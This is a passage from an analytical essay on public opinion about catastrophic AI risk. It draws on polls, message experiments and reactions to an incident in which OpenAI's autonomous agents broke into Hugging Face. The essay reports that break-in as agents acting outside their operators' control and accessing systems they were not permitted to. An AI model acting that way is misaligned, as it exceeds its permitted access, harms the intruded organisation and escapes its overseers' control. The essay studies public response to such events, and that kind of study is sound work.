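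### Did anger over data centres help Coxon's warning spread?

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, far more than earlier warnings from people who had left AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why, when more senior people had already said much the same. Lichtenberg argued that it was partly because the public had become angry about AI data centres. People blamed them for rising electricity bills, and in the first quarter of 2026 local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. By September, a warning about AI companies could reach an audience that already disliked them.

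If this is right, it is the clearest case so far of something like spillover, since a complaint about electricity would have made people more open to a warning about human survival. After a poll on extinction, the news site Talking Points Memo instead described fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as "two distinct channels" of opposition to AI, rather than two expressions of the same hostility.

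Lichtenberg's evidence is the timing of a few warnings. The table compares the three resignation posts for which Lichtenberg gives view counts.

| Resignation | Views | Was most of the public against data centres? | Had the break-in happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | No | No |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million | Opinion was just turning | No |
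| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 100 million | Yes | Yes |

The comparison can't separate the two possible causes, because both were present for Coxon and neither was fully present for the others. The break-in seems at least as good an explanation as hostility to data centres, because it gave readers a recent example of what Coxon was warning about. Sharma's post had fewer views than Leike's, although hostility to data centres was greater by then. That counts slightly against Lichtenberg's explanation, but Sharma's figure covers only the first 48 hours.

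The July letter complicates both explanations. It appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, when data centres were already unpopular, and its signatories were much better known than Coxon. Yet Lichtenberg lists it among the earlier warnings that had less effect. A personal accusation by someone who has just resigned may spread further than a carefully worded request for "technical and governance tools".

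Chance may have mattered too. Lichtenberg describes the availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a belief more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it more. A cascade can start because a few popular accounts happen to share a post early. It can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience is no evidence that the warning was better founded than Sharma's. The view count is also a poor measure of persuasion, because it includes people who disagreed or scrolled past.

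Talking Points Memo has even less evidence, since its short post gives only an impression and doesn't compare the same people's answers to both questions. The two views are also more compatible than they look. Someone may have distinct concerns, opposing a data centre because of its water use and fearing extinction for unrelated reasons, and still be quicker to believe an insider who accuses an AI company of recklessness. A good test would follow people before and after a company proposed a data centre nearby and see whether those who turned against the project also became more afraid of an AI catastrophe.

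Sanders had already combined the two causes in March 2026, four months before the break-in, when he drafted a bill to stop data centre construction until Congress passed laws protecting the public from AI. The first finding in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) concerns warnings of catastrophic consequences from unchecked AI. Local opponents of data centres could support the bill because of their electricity costs, and people who feared catastrophe could support it because it would slow AI development. This is the kind of cooperation Stix and Maas proposed, rather than spillover.

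### The five steps in this case

| Step | Was it met? |
|---|---|
| People notice the event | Yes |
| They attribute it to AI | Yes, though many blamed the company as well |
| Concern spreads to extreme risk | Yes among some experts and politicians |
| People learn that others are concerned | Largely yes within AI companies, less clearly elsewhere |
| Concern gains priority and leads to action | Partly, through investigations, a lawsuit and voluntary promises |

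The first two steps went unusually well, partly because the victim was Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents before anyone had said whose agents they were. An ordinary business might have taken longer to recognise that AI agents were responsible, or might have kept quiet. Hugging Face added that it had used its own AI to detect and analyse the attack, which supports the argument that the answer to dangerous AI is more defensive AI.

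Concern spread most easily to people who were already close to the subject. The day after OpenAI's disclosure became international news, politicians such as Casar called for independent testing to keep people safe from "absolute disaster". Senator Blumenthal said the episode sounded like science fiction but was real. He listed public safety, civil liberties, privacy and national security as being at stake, but not human survival. After Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Both were reacting to Coxon's warning about extinction, so the break-in may have contributed to their responses only indirectly.

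For the fourth step, there is direct evidence that some people were trying to create common knowledge. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on the July letter that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Coxon described a lack of common knowledge, with executives and senior researchers speaking calmly to the press but admitting their fear in private.

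Coxon's post then made some of that private concern public. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent systems. Two more of Anthropic's safety researchers supported the account. This looks like Granovetter's threshold model, in which one person's action makes the next person's easier. But it began with people who worked on safety, and they probably had low thresholds for speaking out.

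People outside the companies were slower to become alarmed. A week after the disclosure, Altman said the break-in was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally" and that he was a little surprised more people didn't feel the same.

The last step is the hardest to attribute to the break-in, because several of the proposals predate it. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, note that in June Anthropic had suggested an option to slow or pause AI development. The same month, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* described a draft federal bill that would make AI companies hire licensed auditors to judge whether they were doing enough about catastrophic risks. The White House accord contains a weaker version of this idea. In Kingdon's terms, solutions already existed when the problem arose, but the political mood in Washington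 favoured voluntary promises.

The US government had also acted more strongly before the break-in than it did afterwards. Earlier in 2026, according to AFP, it cited national security in ordering Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back powerful new models, and both companies complied until the government reversed the orders.

One provision of the accord reflects the break-in more clearly than anything else in federal policy. It says companies should ensure their models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. Like the conventions adopted after Chernobyl, it addresses the harm that had just occurred. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats, but it lets each company keep building more capable models.

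## What polls show before and after the incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed some politicians and AI researchers. Polls can show whether it also made the public more afraid of catastrophe only if they asked the same question before and after the news. This section divides the polls at 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

YouGov has the most relevant series. Since 2023 it has asked Americans in online polls how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Other pollsters have repeated milder questions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks whether AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asks what impact AI will have on the country over ten years. Ipsos asks about AI's effect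 on society in *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* and in a Reuters poll covered in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The Quinnipiac University Poll asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives.

| Answer | Before 21 July 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% in April 2023, 43% in November 2023, 37% in March 2025, 43% in June 2025, 45% in spring 2026 | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in September |
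| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025, 52% in June 2026 | – |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg) | 42% in February and March 2026, 39% in June and July | – |
| AI has a negative effect on society (Ipsos) | 35% in June 2026 | 36% in August, 39% in September |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | About the same in March 2026 | 53% in September |

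### Fear of extinction up to the spring of 2026

In spring 2026, concern about extinction was almost the same as three years earlier. The 45% in YouGov (2026) comes from a poll of 1,099 adult citizens, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. Two polls of that size have to differ by about 5.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The rise from 37% to 43% that YouGov (2025) found between March and June 2025 is barely above that threshold, so it was probably real. The later two-point rise to 45% could easily be chance.

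Those last two readings roughly test whether near-term harms raise fear of extinction. The press had covered suicides linked to chatbots before, but the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death brought a new surge of stories in late August 2025. YouGov found 43% concerned two months before that surge and 45% seven months after. The polls could have missed a rise of a few points, but the surge didn't cause a large, lasting one.

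The total share of people who were concerned held steady, but fewer were unconcerned and more were unsure. In YouGov (2023), a November poll of 1,989 adults, 47% were not very or not at all concerned and 11% were unsure. By spring 2026, 38% were unconcerned and 18% were unsure. The share who were very concerned was 18% both times.

### Liberals became more worried and conservatives did not

In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry about AI ending humanity (45% to 42%). By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

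If moderates' level of concern fell between that of liberals and conservatives, roughly half of Americans were concerned in September. This assumes the groups were about as large as in a May poll by CBS News/YouGov (2026), in which 27% of adults were liberal, 31% moderate and 31% conservative. Concern would then be about five points higher than in the spring.

It is hard to tell how much of the liberal rise came after the break-in. Liberals make up about a quarter of adults, so a 19-point rise among them would add about five points to the national figure, which rose by only two points between November 2023 and spring 2026. Unless other groups became less worried, much of the liberal rise must have come after the spring.

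However, liberals had already become warier of AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found that the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026, a month before the break-in. Among conservative Republicans, it fell by 14 points. One possible explanation is that liberals' general wariness made warnings of extinction easier for them to believe, but separate polls of different people can't confirm this kind of spillover.

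The gap between the parties on extinction also existed before the break-in. In a YouGov poll from early 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that technology of any kind would end the human race.

The partisan gap varies with the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in the autumn. But The Blaze reported that 17% of each side in the Politico poll thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September poll by YouGov, found that views did not closely follow party.

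Political leaders may have widened the gap. By October, President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", while many Democrats demanded tighter control. American opinion on climate change split similarly after disasters.

### Little movement on the milder questions

The Ipsos figures are the closest we have to a before-and-after measure of the break-in. Assuming Ipsos used the same wording each time, the share who saw a negative effect on society rose by one point between June and August, when the break-in became news. It rose another three points by 20 September, after Coxon's resignation and the executives' calls for a slowdown. If opinion did change, the September warnings seem to have mattered more than the break-in. But the September poll had 1,277 respondents, and with samples of that size even a three-point rise could be chance.

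The Quinnipiac result barely changed between March and September, a period that included both the break-in and the warnings. But Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives, and someone can fear an AI takeover and still expect AI to help them personally. In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 57% said AI was bad for society, while 49% said it was bad for them personally (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

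Pew's question has by far the longest series. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when it went from 38% to 52% around the time ChatGPT became widely known. Overall concern has since stayed within two points of 52%, though it has kept rising among adults under 30, reaching 55% in June 2026. If ChatGPT caused the jump, a new capability changed opinion more than any scandal in the following three years.

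Gallup (2026) also found more negative views of AI, especially among young adults, in its yearly survey with Bentley University. Nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor. A yearly survey can't show when during the year people changed their minds, and the Pew figures suggest that young people were turning against AI well before July.

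### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters asked about human survival or extinction that autumn in their own words. The table describes the questions in substance.

| Poll | When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small 15%, none 7%, don't know 15% |
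| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Will AI act on its own to harm people? | Most people worried |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | High 33% |

The figures for the lower half of the Politico scale come from Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, a Russian report on the poll. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* also covers an Associated Press poll from the same week, but the results it reports from that poll concern the environment and data centres.

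None of these results shows a change, because there is no earlier answer to the same question for comparison. Differences between the questions probably account for much of the 28-point gap between YouGov's 45% in the spring and Quinnipiac's 73% in September, so the gap should not be read as a 28-point rise in fear after the break-in.

One difference is the option to be unsure. In YouGov's spring poll, 18% said they weren't sure, compared with about 2% who gave no opinion in Quinnipiac's. Among people who gave an opinion, the figures are 54% and 74%, so uncertainty explains about eight of the 28 points. YouGov's 18% is not unusual. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that up to about a fifth of respondents choose "not sure" on some AI questions. A middle option attracts even more people. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*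 (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and notes that 37% chose the middle answer in Pew's.

The polls also used different standards. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "potentially threaten" human survival, which is a much weaker claim. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, because some people will use it to mean that extinction is likely and others to mean that it would be terrible.

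Answers to questions about likelihood are more consistent across polls. In the Politico poll, 37% saw a significant risk or near certainty, close to the 33% in the ABC poll who saw a high risk. These results suggest that about a third of Americans thought the danger was large. The widely reported figure of 63% also includes people who saw only a moderate risk.

The figure is far lower when pollsters ask people to compare dangers. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, 9% to 16% chose robots or AI, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. Many people who call extinction by AI a risk apparently think several other causes are more likely.

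### Hacking, misuse and extinction

In the ABC poll, taken in the autumn after the break-in, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. That was the highest share for any danger the poll reported, above job losses (65%) and more than twice the share for extinction. We would expect this pattern if the break-in made people worry about similar harm but not about a larger one. But nobody had asked the same question in the spring, and the public may have thought AI hacking likely long before July.

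People also continued to fear human misuse more than AI acting alone. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. CBS News also found more concern about human misuse. Fear of autonomous agents remained less common even after the OpenAI incident, which fitted that fear unusually well because the agents had no instructions to attack anyone. That fear could still have grown since the spring.

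### Fear of extinction without priority

Voters can think that AI will probably end humanity without ranking AI among their top political issues. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% said extinction by AI was likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of respondents said extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

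These three numbers show that voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely to rank AI in their top two than voters who did not. About 2% of voters (27% minus 25%) both expected extinction and ranked AI that high, which is about 7% of those who expected extinction. About 4% of voters ranked AI that high without expecting extinction, which is roughly one in 18 of the other 73%. Because the published figures are rounded, the 7% could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%.

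The same arithmetic suggests that about two-thirds of the voters who prioritised AI didn't think extinction was likely. They presumably had other concerns, such as jobs or data centres. If AI rises on voters' list of priorities, fear of catastrophe may not be the reason.

Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical to voters until it affects their own lives, and that their opinions could then change quickly. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 gave little idea of how badly the decision would hurt Republicans. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worried that it might take a crisis to make AI salient.

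This is a version of the hope that an incident will act as a fire alarm for AI risk, and the agents' break-in at Hugging Face was a poor test of it. The end of *Roe* changed what millions of women could legally do, whereas hardly anyone outside the AI industry had to do anything differently after the break-in. AI ranked low in Pew's and Gallup's autumn polls on priorities, but their questions differ from The Argument's, so they can't show whether the 6% rose or fell.

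All these figures measure people's own views. A fire alarm in the strict sense changes what people think others believe, which a poll could measure by, for example, asking respondents to guess what share of the country fears extinction. If the guesses rose after an incident while the actual share stayed level, the incident would have worked as a fire alarm, but the effect would not show up in ordinary polls.

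### Other causes of concern in 2026

Even a clear rise in fear after July could have had several causes. Politico's pollsters began interviewing on 13 September, days after Coxon's resignation post and the executives' calls for a slowdown. On the last day of interviews, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, appeared at a forum in Washington. In the Reuters poll that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. Most respondents had therefore heard warnings made after July by the time they were polled.

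Concern about extinction was also rising before the break-in, by eight points in YouGov's polls between March 2025 and spring 2026. At that pace, it would have reached about 49% by September, close to the estimate of roughly half. The rise wasn't steady enough to make this a good forecast, but it means September's figure would not have been surprising without the break-in.

Fear for jobs grew over the same period. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Pew found a rise from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, almost entirely among Democrats, who went from 58% to 75%. In the CBS News poll, people who thought AI would take jobs were more pessimistic about AI in other respects. Fear for jobs could have made liberals more likely to believe in worse outcomes, or a general dislike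 of AI could have caused both.

Anger about data centres had also built up by mid-July. Annenberg found that opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country did not rise and may have fallen slightly. This counts against Lichtenberg's suggestion that hostility to data centres makes people more receptive to warnings about AI, at least as a general rule. The evidence isn't decisive, because Annenberg did not ask about extinction in these surveys, and people may become more receptive to warnings but not more worried until they hear one.

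### What a panel could settle

Annenberg used a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. Of about 1,300 respondents in the summer, 1,241 had also taken part in the spring. Most polls interview a fresh sample each time, so an apparent change may only mean that the second sample happened to include more worried people. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes much of that noise. For the question about AI's impact on the country, Annenberg could measure the change to within 3.7 points by following individuals, compared with 4.8 points by treating the two waves as separate samples.

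A panel can also show changes in opinion that cancel out in averages. Concern among conservatives in YouGov's series was almost the same in 2023 and 2026. Few of them may have changed their minds, or the break-in may have frightened some while Trump's dismissal of the danger reassured as many others.

Annenberg's second wave ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so it is a good baseline. A useful third wave would have gone out in early August, when people could have heard about the break-in but not about Coxon, and a fourth in late September. Each would have included YouGov's question on extinction, an open-ended question about the country's most important problem and a question about which AI stories people had heard.

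With the answers, researchers could compare people who noticed the break-in with people who didn't. If concern rose from 45% to 52% among those who noticed and from 40% to 44% among those who didn't, the four-point rise among those who didn't would have to come from other causes. Subtracting it from the seven-point rise among those who noticed would leave about three points to attribute to the break-in.

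A rougher version may be possible with data already collected. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) surveyed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August, so OpenAI's disclosure fell in the middle of the fieldwork. Comparing people who answered before 21 July with those who answered afterwards would resemble the studies of opinion around American disasters. The main risk is that people who answer an online survey quickly differ from those who take weeks, and that difference could look like an effect of the news.

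A panel can also mislead, because people choose what news to follow. Those who noticed the break-in were probably already more interested in AI, and their concern might have been rising faster than other people's before July. Researchers would need at least two survey waves from before the break-in to check this.

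## Experiments and message tests

Experiments avoid this weakness of panels by randomly assigning what people read. If a thousand people are assigned to read about a biased algorithm and another thousand aren't, the two groups should otherwise be much alike, so a large difference in their fear of catastrophe must come from the story.

The biggest experiment on this subject mainly tested the opposite effect, the distraction hypothesis that warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms.

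### What warnings of catastrophe did to concern about present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods for all three experiments.

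Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in writing style.

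Participants then rated extreme risks, present harms and benefits on three measures. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was the chance of the problem happening within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened.

The table shows the effect of the extreme-risk headlines. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want this below 0.05.

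| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause extreme harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
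| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extreme-risk headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, as it would if 28 in every 100 people moved up one point and the rest stayed the same.

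The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If the headlines had no effect, about three of 69 uncorrected tests would pass the usual threshold by chance.

The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in May, which just misses the threshold. In June, with more Americans, the same rating rose slightly. The June result is precise enough to make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely, so any distraction of this kind is probably small.

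In June, participants still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extreme ones, and more likely to do so, though they expected about the same impact from both.

Hoes cautiously concluded in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones. The experiments leave open whether talk of catastrophe diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human traits to AI, points out.

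### What headlines about present harms did to fear of catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi found only that reading about extinction didn't clearly lower concern about bias. To show spillover, they would have had to find that reading about bias raised fear of extinction. Readers could easily mistake the finding for spillover, since the LessWrong post that presents the experiments is titled *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which suggests that one worry about AI adds to another.

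The February experiment found a small effect across the two kinds of risk. After reading about catastrophe, people also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, and this rise was about two-thirds as large as the rise in their ratings of extreme harm. But concern spread from extreme risk to present harms, and the evidence for this weakened in June. The control group read nothing, so part of the effect could come from reading any alarming news about AI.

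Hoes and Gilardi asked people who had read about present harms to rate extreme risks too, so their data can be used to test for spillover. Their article plots each group's average ratings but does not estimate how reading about present harms affected ratings of extreme risks. The data are public, so another researcher could estimate this without recruiting new participants.

Such a calculation would have a good chance of detecting a spillover of about 0.15 points on the five-point scale, a little over half the effect of the headlines about catastrophe itself, but could easily miss a smaller one. This assumes that the random error in the effects is about 0.05 points, as it was in June.

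A published factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, separated extreme AI risks from present harms. People therefore seem to think of them as different subjects, which is slight evidence against concern spreading easily from one to the other. Reading about a biased algorithm may still make someone fear extinction, but they would have to connect the two subjects first.

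Even a clear effect in these data would concern belief more than salience, because capability, likelihood and impact are all judgements about what AI could or will do.

### Which messages make people want to act

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages about AI would lead people to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Then they showed 1,063 Americans 15 random sets of four messages and asked them to pick the strongest and weakest in each.

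Jobs was the strongest theme on average, and children was also among the strongest. Existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most population groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method ranks messages well because people can't call everything important, as they can on an ordinary rating scale. But it gives only relative scores, which don't show whether all, some or none of the 18 messages would have moved anyone to sign a petition.

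The test also didn't measure concern about extreme risk. Someone who thought extinction likely might still choose a message about jobs, because a petition could plausibly save jobs but seems useless against a superintelligence. Every respondent saw messages on a mix of themes, so Trippenbach and colleagues couldn't check whether people who had read only about jobs feared extinction more or less than others did.

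In the middle of the ranking, messages about weapons of mass destruction, which most people would call a catastrophic risk, did better than messages about inequality or mental health, so near and concrete harms don't always do better. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about global security raised the score for weapons. One very unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, also lowered the score for mental health. Still, the weak result for existential risk doesn't seem to apply to every catastrophic risk, perhaps because a weapon is easier to picture than a machine that takes over.

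Trippenbach and colleagues use "spillover" to describe their hope that campaigns about present harms will lead to laws, such as mandatory tests before a model's release, that also reduce extreme risks. They call this pathway "contingent", partly because campaigns could provoke the industry to fight back. Their message test can't show whether such laws would follow.

A larger trial also found extinction to be a poor motivator. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, describes how the research organisation Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults in March 2026 to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of willingness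 to act than saying they would sign one.

Messages about jobs did much worse in the British trial than in the American test, though the two are hard to compare because the American test had no environmental theme. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. That could explain why a local data centre draws more protesters than the risk of extinction does, since residents have somebody to be angry with and a decision they can still stop.

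Social Change Lab's funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, proposed eight groups of participants in each country. This design could test whether reading about the environment or jobs also affects fear of extinction, if researchers asked every group how much they feared extinction, since a measure of willingness to act can't replace that question.

### Stories of real harms

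*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an honours thesis in which Tabi Ward came closer to testing spillover. Ward's team wrote stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. All were based on news reports except one about a nerve agent. For each topic, one version described a single victim and another gave statistics. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

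Every story raised concern, and the stories about a single victim raised it more. Participants also found those stories more vivid, which seemed to account for the difference. This supports the premise that concrete harms make people more concerned, but the study measured concern about AI risks in general, so a participant who became worried only about facial recognition would also have given a higher rating. Part of the rise could also have come from participants answering the same questions twice and guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

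The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only invented one. As in the American message test, a weapon did better than some harms that AI already causes. An incident may therefore not have to be real to alarm people, as long as they can picture somebody suffering from it.

Explaining bias well could make catastrophe seem less plausible. In the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), researchers asked 250 people what AI was, and some described it as sentient and autonomous. The researchers then showed them short definitions of AI as a process that finds patterns in data. The two most effective definitions made people focus less on AI as sentient or conscious.

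That makes bias easier to understand, because a program that copies patterns will copy prejudice too. But it also makes AI sound like a tool that could never act against its owners. The definitions don't contradict the argument for extreme risk, since an AI system wouldn't need to be conscious to escape control, but a reader might well think they do.

The institute then tested messages about bias on 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, including a randomly chosen control group that read nothing. In the first round, it asked people to rank bias in AI against five other problems, including data security and internet addiction. The list did not include human extinction, so the ranking could not show whether messages about bias also change concern about extinction.

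King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv in which more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm. Weeks later, having had an "AI boss" made little difference to people's views on AI in government decisions, whereas factual information changed them significantly. Although the experiment wasn't about harm, it gives some reason to expect that an AI incident would need an accompanying explanation to affect people's views on catastrophic risk.

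### A script that moved from present problems to catastrophe

Engagious, a message-testing consultancy, made the most direct attempt to lead people from near-term harms to extreme risk. In July and August 2026, it played scripts about AI to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the script worked best when it began with jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy, then moved to the story of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, then to catastrophic risks, and finally to proposals for regulation.

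The July script supported its warning of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the three executives with the break-in, and reports that this had "a sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer thought the future dangers were far-fetched, and many were horrified.

If Engagious's account is right, it is evidence against the idea that ordinary AI harms will make catastrophic risk salient. The firm had expected to win people's trust by starting with their present concerns, then use that trust to introduce catastrophic risk. In July that approach didn't persuade conservatives. The firm says it hadn't foreseen that people would need a real example to find extreme risk plausible. The example it found was a system acting outside its operators' control.

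This evidence is weak, however, because the firm's summary gives no scores or group sizes, and focus groups are small. If, hypothetically, ten conservatives took part in each round and each had a 50% chance of finding the script convincing whatever it said, there would be about a 13% chance that at least three more people found it convincing in August than in July.

The firm also did not assign people at random to hear about the executives or the break-in. Everyone in the first round heard one version and everyone in the second heard the other, so differences between the two groups or in the news could explain the result. For instance, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI between the rounds.

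The script changed in other ways too. The firm replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants hadn't believed of themselves, with a claim that AI is dehumanising. It also added a line to the August script acknowledging that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*. That line could have made sceptics more willing to listen, even without the break-in.

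Engagious was looking for a story that would build support for regulation, and reported in its summary that it had found one. Playing the two versions in the same week, each to a randomly chosen half of every group, would have made the comparison fairer.

Despite these problems, the summary usefully reports that most participants had not heard of the break-in, even though the second round took place more than three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. If the public was similarly unaware, polls in August were unlikely to show much effect. The incident might have alarmed many more people if they had known about it.

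The July groups also supported all six proposed measures, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures included government testing of AI systems for risks, mandatory incident reporting and a switch to turn off AI in a crisis. These measures could reduce extreme risk, so politicians might win support for them without first persuading anyone that the risk is real.

### An audience that was already worried

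Arguments can change people's estimates even without an incident. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at Nate Soares's talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard University in March. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 answered both before and after the talk.

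The average estimate rose six points, from about 51% to 57%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but that overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range.

| How much they had heard of the argument | People | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
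| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people, so it is weak evidence. The larger changes among newcomers are consistent with the science-funding experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, in which almost all the change in policy views came from people who knew little about the subject.

But this was a very unusual audience. People had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and 93% already agreed before Soares spoke that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no comparison group, and some people may have given higher answers because they had just heard the speaker argue for them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge these limits. The survey shows that an hour of argument and discussion can shift willing listeners' views a little, at least while they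 are still at the event.

### How long persuasion lasts

Most of these studies measured opinions within minutes of the message, but laws take months to pass. Experiments on other political subjects suggest that much of the effect disappears within that time.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a language model for nine minutes on average. A month later, 36% to 42% of the change in their opinions remained.

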